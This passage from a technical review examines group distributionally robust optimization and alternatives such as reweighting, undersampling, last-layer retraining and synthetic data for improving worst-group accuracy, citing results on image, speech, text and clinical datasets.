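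| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group, of all training examples | 56 of 4,795 | 1,387 of 162,770 | 1,521 of 206,175 |
| Average loss, fitted almost perfectly | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
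| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO's gain depends on which average-loss network it is compared with. On Waterbirds the strong penalty made average-loss training much worse, so group DRO leads by 63 points over the network with the strong penalty and 25 over the one without it. The corresponding leads on CelebA are 49 and 46 points. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where the gain came from combining group DRO with early stopping. With early stopping, average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower under group DRO than under average-loss training.

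The Waterbirds result also benefited from balanced backgrounds in the validation set, the data used to choose settings. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data, as it is for most developers.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups do worse on new data than their training results suggest. In Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. An algorithm that compares training losses therefore underestimates how badly the network serves the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on n_g, the number of training examples in the group:

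$$\min_\theta\ \max_g \left\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where L̂_g is the group's average training loss and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The new term has the same form as the learning curve in which error falls with the square root of the number of examples. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, it is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The small group then keeps its priority until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's.

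The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds, which removed more than a third of the remaining errors, and by 1.1 points on CelebA. Average accuracy fell on Waterbirds. With C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and it improved the small groups but made the large ones worse.

### Fixed weights and imprecise groups

A developer could instead give small groups a fixed extra weight, for example by sampling every group equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this on the two image datasets, it did much better than average-loss training and slightly worse than group DRO. On MultiNLI, it did worse than average-loss training in both average and worst-group accuracy.

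Group DRO and training with fixed weights also differ in theory. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two examples in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

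They also tried group DRO with badly chosen groups. They replaced the gender label in CelebA with a label for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used those four groups.

### Losses that cannot be compared

Group DRO focuses training on the group with the highest loss, but in speech recognition a high loss often doesn't mean that the network should do better for that group. Many systems use a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short frame of a recording, the network gives a probability to each character and to a blank. The program then merges repeated characters and removes blanks, so many frame-by-frame sequences stand for the same text. For example, "c-aa-t" and "cca-t", where "-" is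 a blank, both become "cat". The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that produce the correct text. The probability of each sequence is a product with one factor per frame, so a long recording tends to have a higher loss than a short one, even if the network transcribes it better.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, show how this affects group DRO when the groups are languages. In their data, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the network recognised best. Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or of the text did not solve the problem, because languages also differ in acoustics and in how much of their loss training cannot remove.

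Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches with about the same total duration of audio, and it divides the loss in the weight update by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}.$$

A group with a large weight now gains less weight from the same loss. In the earlier example, with losses fixed at 0.2 and 1.0, group DRO moves towards weights of 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the new rule settles at 0.1 and 0.9, because L_g/(q_g + α) is then the same for both groups. As α grows, the rule behaves more like group DRO.

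Bartelds and colleagues adapted two pretrained speech networks, MMS and XLS-R, to five sets of six languages. Each set combined languages that existing systems recognise well, moderately and badly. Every language had one hour of training data, but they repeated two of the sets with more data where it was available, for 14 comparisons in all. They measured the character error rate, which can exceed 100% because added characters count as errors. The table gives four of the comparisons.

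| Worst language (network) | Worst: baseline | Worst: group DRO | Worst: CTC-DRO | Average: baseline | Average: group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese (MMS, more data) | 66.9% | 105.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Southern Min (MMS) | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| Japanese (MMS) | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| Khmer (XLS-R) | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |

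Group DRO raised the error for the worst-performing language in seven of the 14 comparisons and the average error in all of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest error for the worst-performing language in all 14 and the lowest average error in 13. Its largest gain was for Cantonese with XLS-R and more data, where the error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still too high for a usable transcript.

Both changes mattered. On the set that includes Japanese, MMS trained without the matched durations had an error rate of 84.6% on its worst language. Without the smoother weights, that rate was 102.1%, and the average over all six languages rose to 97.9%. With 18 languages and equal amounts of data, the error rate on the worst language fell by less, about 9% relative to the baseline.

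Group DRO can work in speech recognition. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) applied it to accented English with two other families of models, Whisper and Seamless. Group DRO narrowed the differences between accents more than average-loss training did, and a combination of several objectives did better still.

### Subtracting what a group cannot improve

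Another way to make losses comparable is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model could reach for that group. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) estimates this lowest loss and calls the remainder the excess loss. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.9 and could reach 0.8, while another has a loss of 0.5 and could reach 0.1. Group DRO puts more weight on the first group because its loss is higher, but training on excess loss puts more weight on the second, whose loss could fall by 0.4 rather than 0.1.

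Such differences are common in medicine because patients have different tests. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests for the same population can lower the best achievable loss but not raise it. They trained a model to grade breast density from mammograms, with groups defined by which of four views an examination included. Their model's worst-group loss was 1.05, compared with 3.04 for REMIND, a recent method that trains on the worst group's unadjusted loss. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.2% against 64.2%, so its loss was probably lower because its wrong predictions were less confident. The two models also differ in design, so the subtraction may explain only part of the difference in loss.

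On data from a survey of 17,005 American adults, plain group DRO predicted cardiovascular disease better than the new method. It used only the measurements available for everyone and had a worst-group loss of 0.523, against 0.548. The groups' best achievable losses were similar in this survey, so subtracting them changed little.

Estimates of the best achievable loss are least reliable for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, a safety margin for uncertainty reduced the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so almost all of the hospital's loss counted as excess. Training on excess loss also raises an ethical problem. If a group is hard to predict because doctors order fewer tests for its members, the method gives the group lower priority for that reason. Its patients need more tests, and changing the training cannot provide them.

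### Skin images and the unexpected groups

Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, checked which groups the algorithm favours. They used ISIC, a collection of skin images in which bandages appear beside many benign lesions but no malignant ones, so a network can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign. The researchers digitally added bandages to a small number of images of malignant lesions, creating a rare group that contradicts the correlation.

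Group DRO raised the weights of the two groups without bandages, when it should have raised the weight of the rare group. The algorithm compares average losses within groups, so the rare group began with the same weight as the others, far more than its share of the images. The network learned the rare group's few examples quickly, so their training loss fell and the groups without bandages had the highest losses. When Kumar and colleagues added the adjustment for group size, the weight moved to the rare group.

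Accuracy on malignant lesions with a bandage was 55.6% with average-loss training, 76.3% with group DRO and 80.3% with the size adjustment. Group DRO therefore helped the rare group substantially without favouring it. Equal starting weights cannot fully explain this gain, since fixed equal weights reached only 59.3%.

A second experiment used Fitzpatrick, a set of skin images graded from type 1, the lightest skin, to type 6, the darkest. Malignant lesions make up a smaller share of the images of darker skin. For malignant lesions in types 5 and 6, the AUC rose from 0.81 with average-loss training to 0.85 with group DRO and 0.88 with the size adjustment. But for non-neoplastic conditions (those that are not growths) in the same skin types, the AUC fell from 0.86 with average-loss training to 0.83 with group DRO and 0.79 with the size adjustment.

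### Wrong labels

Mislabelled examples also raise a group's loss. If 20% of the labels in a group with two possible answers are wrong at random, even a classifier that knows every true answer and allows for the errors has an expected loss of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50,$$

while the loss of a cleanly labelled group can approach zero. The algorithm then keeps adding weight to the group from which it has the least to learn.

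*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) shows that noisy labels in one group can make group DRO neglect the others. The experiment used a simple classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. Group DRO trained on that group alone. The worst group's loss on clean test data was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with the paper's own method, which favours the group whose training most reduces the average loss over all groups.

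Small groups pose a different risk, because a large weight on a few examples magnifies whatever is unusual about them. In another experiment by Piratla and colleagues, the groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples. Group DRO divided its weight equally between one large group and the group of two, so each of the two examples counted about 250 times as much as an example from the large group. If one of them had been mislabeled, that example would have had a quarter of the total training weight, and the adjustment for group size would make this worse. The worst group's test loss was 0.77 with group DRO, against 0.59 for the alternative. The researchers designed these problems to expose the weakness, but they found the same pattern with a deep network and images of handwritten digits.

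Mislabelled examples are also a problem for group DRO on the standard datasets. When *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) flipped random labels in MultiNLI, its own method, which does not need group labels, kept a higher accuracy than group DRO. Methods that look for difficult examples instead of using group labels can have the same problem. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), one of them gave extra weight mainly to mislabelled examples.

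Programs often extract the labels for medical data from radiologists' reports, and may do so less accurately for some patients. Group DRO would then train hardest on the least reliable labels. A developer cannot tell from the training loss alone whether a group is difficult or badly labelled, and would have to check a sample of its labels.

### Penalties on uneven weights

Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep the weights from concentrating on one or two groups. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses a smoother weight update, reports an extreme setting in which more than 94% of the weight went to two of nine groups and one group received none. When this happens, groups of intermediate difficulty have little influence on training, even if the network could improve on them.

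A common remedy is a penalty on unequal weights. For G groups, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g - \lambda \sum_g q_g \ln (G q_g).$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights. It is zero when every weight is 1/G and grows as the weights become less equal. Setting the derivatives to a common constant, because the weights must add up to 1, gives

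$$q_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}.$$

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, their weights are 0.31 and 0.69 for λ = 1, and 0.17 and 0.83 for λ = 0.5. The weights approach 0 and 1 as λ approaches zero, and become nearly equal as λ grows. Unlike the original algorithm, this rule does not keep adding weight to a group whose loss stays high.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this penalty during pretraining, when a network learns from recordings without transcripts. In BEST-RQ, a program assigns each short stretch of sound to one of 1,024 entries in a randomly generated codebook. The program then hides parts of the recording, and the network predicts the entries for the hidden parts. Some random codebooks produce better training tasks than others, so Khan and colleagues used four at once and treated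 each as a group. The groups are therefore versions of the task, and every recording belongs to all four.

At one point in training, the four losses were 3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58, and the weights were 0.23, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.28, matching the formula with λ = 1. Without the penalty, all the weight was on the codebook with the highest loss, although its loss was only 0.04 above the next highest. Khan and colleagues pretrained the network on 8,122 hours of speech in five languages, then trained it on transcripts in each language and measured its word error rate.

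| Pretraining | Average of five languages | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 26.0% |
| One codebook | 9.3% | 20.8% |
| Four codebooks, equal weights | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| Group DRO, λ = 0.5 | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| Group DRO, λ = 1.0 | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Group DRO, λ = 1.5 | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Training on the hardest codebook alone gave worse results than weighting all codebooks equally, while moderately favoring harder codebooks gave better results, at all three strengths of the penalty. Portuguese, which had by far the least data, improved the most. But Khan and colleagues did not weight languages or speakers, so this is evidence about the penalty and only indirectly about demographic groups.

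Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, applied group DRO with a KL penalty to demographic groups. They trained a network to sort chest CT scans into four classes: two kinds of lung cancer, COVID-19 and healthy lungs. Sex and diagnosis together defined eight groups, the smallest of which, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five of the 734 training scans. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. For this group, the score was 0.46 with the best alternative loss and 0.53 with plain group DRO. With the penalty added, it was 0.33 at a penalty of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.3, 0.64 at 0.5 and 0.32 at 1.0.

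The score of 0.64 is the paper's main result for this group, but such an erratic pattern suggests chance, and the validation set had only 155 scans. The formulas are another reason for doubt, because they add the penalty to the loss that trains the network but leave it out of the update to the group weights. The penalty depends only on the group weights, so adding it to the loss cannot change the network's parameters. If the code follows the formulas, the penalty had no effect, and the differences between its settings are random variation.

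The developer must also choose the strength of a penalty. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) makes this choice part of the training. An inner problem trains the network with a given limit on how unequal the weights may be, and an outer problem adjusts the limit according to the loss on validation data. The developer then doesn't have to guess the limit, but the validation set must contain enough people from the smallest group, and scans set aside for validation can't be used for training.

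## Balancing, reweighting and adding data

Group DRO changes each group's weight during training. Developers can instead set the balance between groups in advance, by changing which examples the network sees or how much each one counts. They can also retrain only part of the network on balanced data, or add examples from groups on which it performs poorly.

### Three ways to balance the loss

Suppose a training set contains 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. At some point in training, the average loss is 0.2 for the majority and 1.0 for the minority. The average over everyone is

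0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28,

and the minority accounts for 36% of it (0.10 of 0.28).

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that is larger for small groups. The usual factor is one divided by the group's share of the data, p̂_g. With G groups, the loss becomes

$$\hat R_{\text{rw}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{G\,\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where g_i is the group of example i. In the example, this is the plain average of the two group losses, 0.6.

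Oversampling has the same effect by drawing minority examples more often during training. Undersampling randomly removes majority examples until the groups are the same size.

| Method | Majority examples | Minority examples | Loss | Minority's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 900, once each | 100, once each | 0.28 | 36% |
| Reweighting | 900, weight 0.56 | 100, weight 5 | 0.60 | 83% |
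| Oversampling | 900, once each | 100, nine times each | 0.60 | 83% |
| Undersampling | 100, once each | 100, once each | about 0.60 | about 83% |

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared data balancing with the more elaborate methods of the time. Balancing reached similar worst-group accuracy, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

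The three balanced losses are equal in the table, but the networks that come out of training can differ a great deal.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

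As with group DRO, the weights have little to act on once the loss on every training example is near zero. They might still influence where the boundary between the two predictions ends up, but a small example shows that this influence fades too. Suppose a model uses a single measurement x. A healthy minority patient has x = −1 and an ill majority patient has x = 3. The model's score is a(x − b), where b is the boundary and a is the steepness, and a positive score means "ill". If the minority patient has r times the weight of the other, the total loss is approximately

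$$e^{-a(3-b)}+r\,e^{-a(b+1)}.$$

(The exponential is close to the usual loss when predictions are correct and confident.) Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

$$b = 1+\frac{\ln r}{2a}.$$

With equal weights, the boundary is at 1, halfway between the patients. With r = 9 and a = 1, it is at 2.10, farther from the minority patient. But both predictions are already correct, so training can keep reducing the loss by increasing a. The boundary moves back to 1.11 when a = 10 and to 1.01 when a = 100.

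The maximum-margin solution is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, rely on an earlier proof that weighted and unweighted training both lead to this solution when a linear model can separate the training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of importance weighting in deep networks.

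The formula also explains why a penalty on large parameters helps. The penalty limits a, so the term with r doesn't vanish. In the 2018 experiments, such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The penalty also makes the weights harder to choose, because a group's influence then depends on the penalty's strength as well as on the group's weight.

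### Why discarding data can work better

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA with reweighting. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images, and it misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. Wide networks fitted every training image and had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%.

They propose that a large network can fit a case that breaks the general pattern by memorising details peculiar to it, but that training tends to favour solutions that require little memorising. Suppose that the real signs of a disease are noisy and point to the wrong answer for 200 of the 1,000 people in the example, while a spurious feature is wrong only for the 100 people in the minority. A network that relies on the real signs has to memorise 200 people, and one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 100, so training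 favours the spurious feature.

Reweighting doesn't change these numbers, but undersampling to 100 people per group changes them to 40 and 100, which favours the real signs. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, over ten points lower than the narrow network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about 11% for both.

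*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) uses geometry to explain why discarding data to equalise group sizes can help the worst-off group. The usual bounds on error cannot explain this benefit, because they get worse with less data. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group usually has more of them than a small one, which pushes the boundary off-centre. Making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry.

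Large networks are not harmful in themselves. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger networks trained on average loss did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and sometimes did better. Size appeared to do damage in the 2020 experiments because reweighting helped the narrow network but stopped helping as the networks grew.

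Oversampling also risks overfitting, because the network sees the same few people repeatedly. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports tests that balanced the labels rather than the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training with both oversampling and reweighting. The network probably overfitted to the minority examples with the rarer label, and stopping early appeared to prevent most of the drop in accuracy.

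Some adjustments to the loss still have an effect after a network has fitted all its training data. In the simplified model studied in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024), the adjustment that lowers the worst group's error raises the majority group's error.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features in the network's representation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that networks trained in the ordinary way already learn the features needed to classify minority groups, but that the last layer gives too much weight to spurious features.

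A network might detect a collapsed lung from two features, the faint line on the X-ray and the chest drain. Each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and a positive total means disease. If the last layer gives the line a weight of 1 and the drain a weight of 2, an untreated patient with the line but no drain scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network misses the disease. A new last layer trained on balanced data would give the drain little weight, because drains are as common among healthy patients as among ill ones in that data. With weights of 2 for the line and 0.1 for the drain, the same patient scores 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the network detects the disease.

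The method, which they call deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data with the average loss.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. From data kept out of training, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
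5. Repeat with ten different balanced samples and average the ten sets of weights.

Only the held-out set needs group labels, and the retraining takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with published results for other methods.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Undersampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
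| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining had an average accuracy 1 to 5 points lower than average-loss training. The comparison with group DRO gives last-layer retraining a slight advantage, because it trains on the group-labelled validation data that group DRO uses only to choose settings.

To check that networks had learned the birds' features, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. One network had trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on the grey ones, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey pictures. It had learned to recognise the birds, but it relied on the background when there was one. The network had also been pretrained on a large general collection of photographs,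 which probably helped, although the researchers report similar results on other data without pretraining.

The claim failed in an extreme case. In a set of composite images, the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half a car or a truck. A new last layer could distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy when the digit predicted the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it did so in all of them.

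Medical images are a harder test than bird images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used the ISIC skin images, in which coloured patches (bandages) appear only beside benign lesions. They added patches to some malignant images.

| Accuracy | Average-loss training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
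| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

The network missed far fewer cancers, but it wrongly flagged 22% of benign lesions without a patch as cancer, up from 6%. That group then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, rather than by the 21 points shown in the first row.

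Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated each feature. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a mixed feature but cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

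In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages while keeping the amount of data constant. Some researchers had earlier reported gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, but those gains came from unintentional balancing, for instance from a validation set that happened to have more even groups.

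This is a problem for a developer with no balanced data, but it supports the claim about features. Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. If features learned from unbalanced data were much worse, the two results should have differed.

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on patient records in *Beyond Demographic Balance*. They trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to predict deaths in intensive care using data from 17,883 stays at a Boston hospital. They then froze most of the LSTM and replaced its last layer with a small new network, which they trained on equal numbers of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median false positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients with Medicare and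 from 23% to 18% for those with Medicaid. The modified model still identified about 80% or more of the patients who died.

Reweighting brought false alarms close to zero, but it identified a median of only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. Its AUC was high, however, so a lower threshold might have caught many of the deaths it missed.

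### When average-loss training is hard to beat

The benchmarks in which balancing helps most contain a strong spurious correlation, often because researchers put it there. Ordinary hospital records may not. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions in three American databases, the largest of which covered 212,140 patients at Stanford. They defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and compared average-loss training on all patients with four alternatives. Most of the models were neural networks. For deaths in hospital at Stanford, the results were:

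| Alternative | Result compared with average-loss training on everyone |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each group | No general gain; better calibration for ages 18 to 44 |
| Equal numbers from each group in every batch | No general gain; better calibration for Black patients |
| Choosing settings by the worst group's AUC | Overall AUC about 0.007 higher; no gain for the worst group |
| Group DRO and variants of it | No general gain; worse for younger patients when age defined the groups |

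Results on the other four prediction tasks were similar. Training on everyone's data to minimize average loss was, with few exceptions, the best choice overall and for each group. The simpler alternatives usually did better than DRO.

One reason may be that training a separate or balanced model loses useful data from other patients. Another may be that the groups were not defined by both attribute and label, so balancing them did not break a link between the two. Pfohl and colleagues point out that their datasets were large and rarer groups might benefit more. The comparison also had limited power to detect gains. About 2% of the 8,189 Black patients at Stanford died, and a quarter of all patients were in the test set, so the results for Black patients rest on roughly 40 deaths. For groups that a model serves badly, the researchers recommend collecting data from more patients or taking more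 informative measurements.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the loss. Gardner and colleagues (2022) compared robust and fairness-oriented methods with ensembles of decision trees on eight tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes and credit. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their data, and an ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. These models are not neural networks, and those in the comparison minimised average loss, with no adjustment to protect small groups.

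At their highest overall accuracy, the tree ensembles matched or beat every other method on worst-group accuracy. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, one of these ensembles, was significantly more accurate than group DRO both overall and on the worst group. Another method's best worst-group accuracy was higher on two datasets, but neither difference was significant. Trees also needed less computation. On the largest dataset, training 12,000 versions of XGBoost took one day on an ordinary CPU, while 3,250 training runs of a DRO network took 58 days of GPU time.

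Gardner and colleagues searched more than 340,000 configurations, so poor tuning probably does not explain the result. They could not explain why tree-based models did so well, but the models' strong overall performance on tabular data probably carries over to small groups. The comparison tested robust methods only with plain feed-forward networks, and pretrained networks for tabular data, such as TabPFN, came later. The result does not apply to images or speech, where neural networks are the standard choice.

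### Adding patients from other hospitals

When a hospital needs more data on a small group, the extra patients often have to come from other hospitals, and they may differ from its own patients in ways that cancel the benefit. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) measured both effects using eICU, a database of intensive care records from 208 American hospitals. For each of the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals and retrained it. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital.

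They repeated this with logistic regression, a tree ensemble and an LSTM. Only the LSTM is a neural network, and the main results come from logistic regression.

The extra patients often improved accuracy for one group and reduced it for another. At one hospital, every source of additional data improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, accuracy rose overall but sometimes fell for Black patients, even when the extra data came from the same hospital.

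Tan and colleagues also recalibrated each model afterwards with isotonic regression, which corrects the predicted probabilities without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted it on 200 patients kept out of training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added hospital.

| Added hospital | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
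|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

They conclude that choosing data carefully and recalibrating generally works best. The table fully supports this only for white patients. For Black patients, the best result came without recalibration, and for both minority groups, recalibration made the worst result worse. This may be because a sample of 200 contains few minority patients, so the correction mostly fits the majority.

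Developers can benefit from the best hospital's data only if they can identify that hospital beforehand. Tan and colleagues tested three rules for this, which were choosing the source with the largest share of a given group, the one with the most members of that group, or the one whose patients from that group most resemble those at the target hospital. With logistic regression, none of the rules was significantly related to the change in the group's accuracy, and the tree ensemble gave similar results. With the LSTM, all three were informative for Black patients but not for the other groups, so the evidence against the rules is weaker for neural networks than the main results suggest.

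Another quantity, mean discrepancy, did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of patients for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who have it. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 20% die, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. When an added hospital reduced this discrepancy for a minority group, the group's accuracy tended to rise. But calculating it requires the true outcomes of patients in the target group, and a developer who has those can measure accuracy directly.

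Small samples limit all these findings. The LSTM results include large gains for Black patients at two hospitals where about 2% of patients are Black, which is six or seven people in a test set of 400. One extra correct prediction raises the group's accuracy by about 15 points, although averaging over five splits of the data reduces the noise.

### Synthetic images for small groups

Developers can use generative models to add examples without finding more patients. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. To balance a training set, a developer can generate as many X-rays as needed of, for example, Black women in their seventies with fluid around the lungs.

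*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) presents one such generator for chest X-rays, RoentGen-v2. Across five test datasets, classifiers trained only on its images had an AUC 2.1% higher on average than classifiers trained on real ones, and training on both raised the gain to 2.7%. The paper also reports smaller differences between groups on several datasets from other sources. The generator was trained on a single dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and a program extracted the classifiers' disease labels from radiologists' reports.

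*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) provides the strongest recent comparison between generators, because it tests the resulting classifiers on real X-rays from two sources and repeats the training. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had a mean AUC of 0.796 on MIMIC-CXR with images from CompDiff and 0.785 with images from RoentGen-v2. On CheXpert, the figures were 0.736 and 0.728. The classifiers trained on CompDiff images also wrongly reported "no finding" for fewer ill patients, both overall and in the comparisons by sex, race and age.

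The improvement is consistent but small. AUC fell by about 0.06 for both sets of classifiers when they were moved from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, several times the difference between the generators. These figures also compare two kinds of synthetic images, so they do not show how much synthetic images help a small group compared with training on real images.

*FairGen* (2026) reports much larger numbers, with fairness gains of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans. These figures combine several measures of the differences between groups. One is demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group and so penalises a correct model when a disease is more common in one of them. Levelling down can also shrink a gap, so the percentages alone do not show that any patient received a more accurate diagnosis.

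A generator's training data limits what its synthetic images can add. If the generator was trained on 50 X-rays from a group, it has no other direct information about how disease looks in that group. It can use patterns from other groups, for example by combining what it learned from older patients and from women to generate X-rays of older women. The results are reliable only if those patterns combine the same way in real patients.

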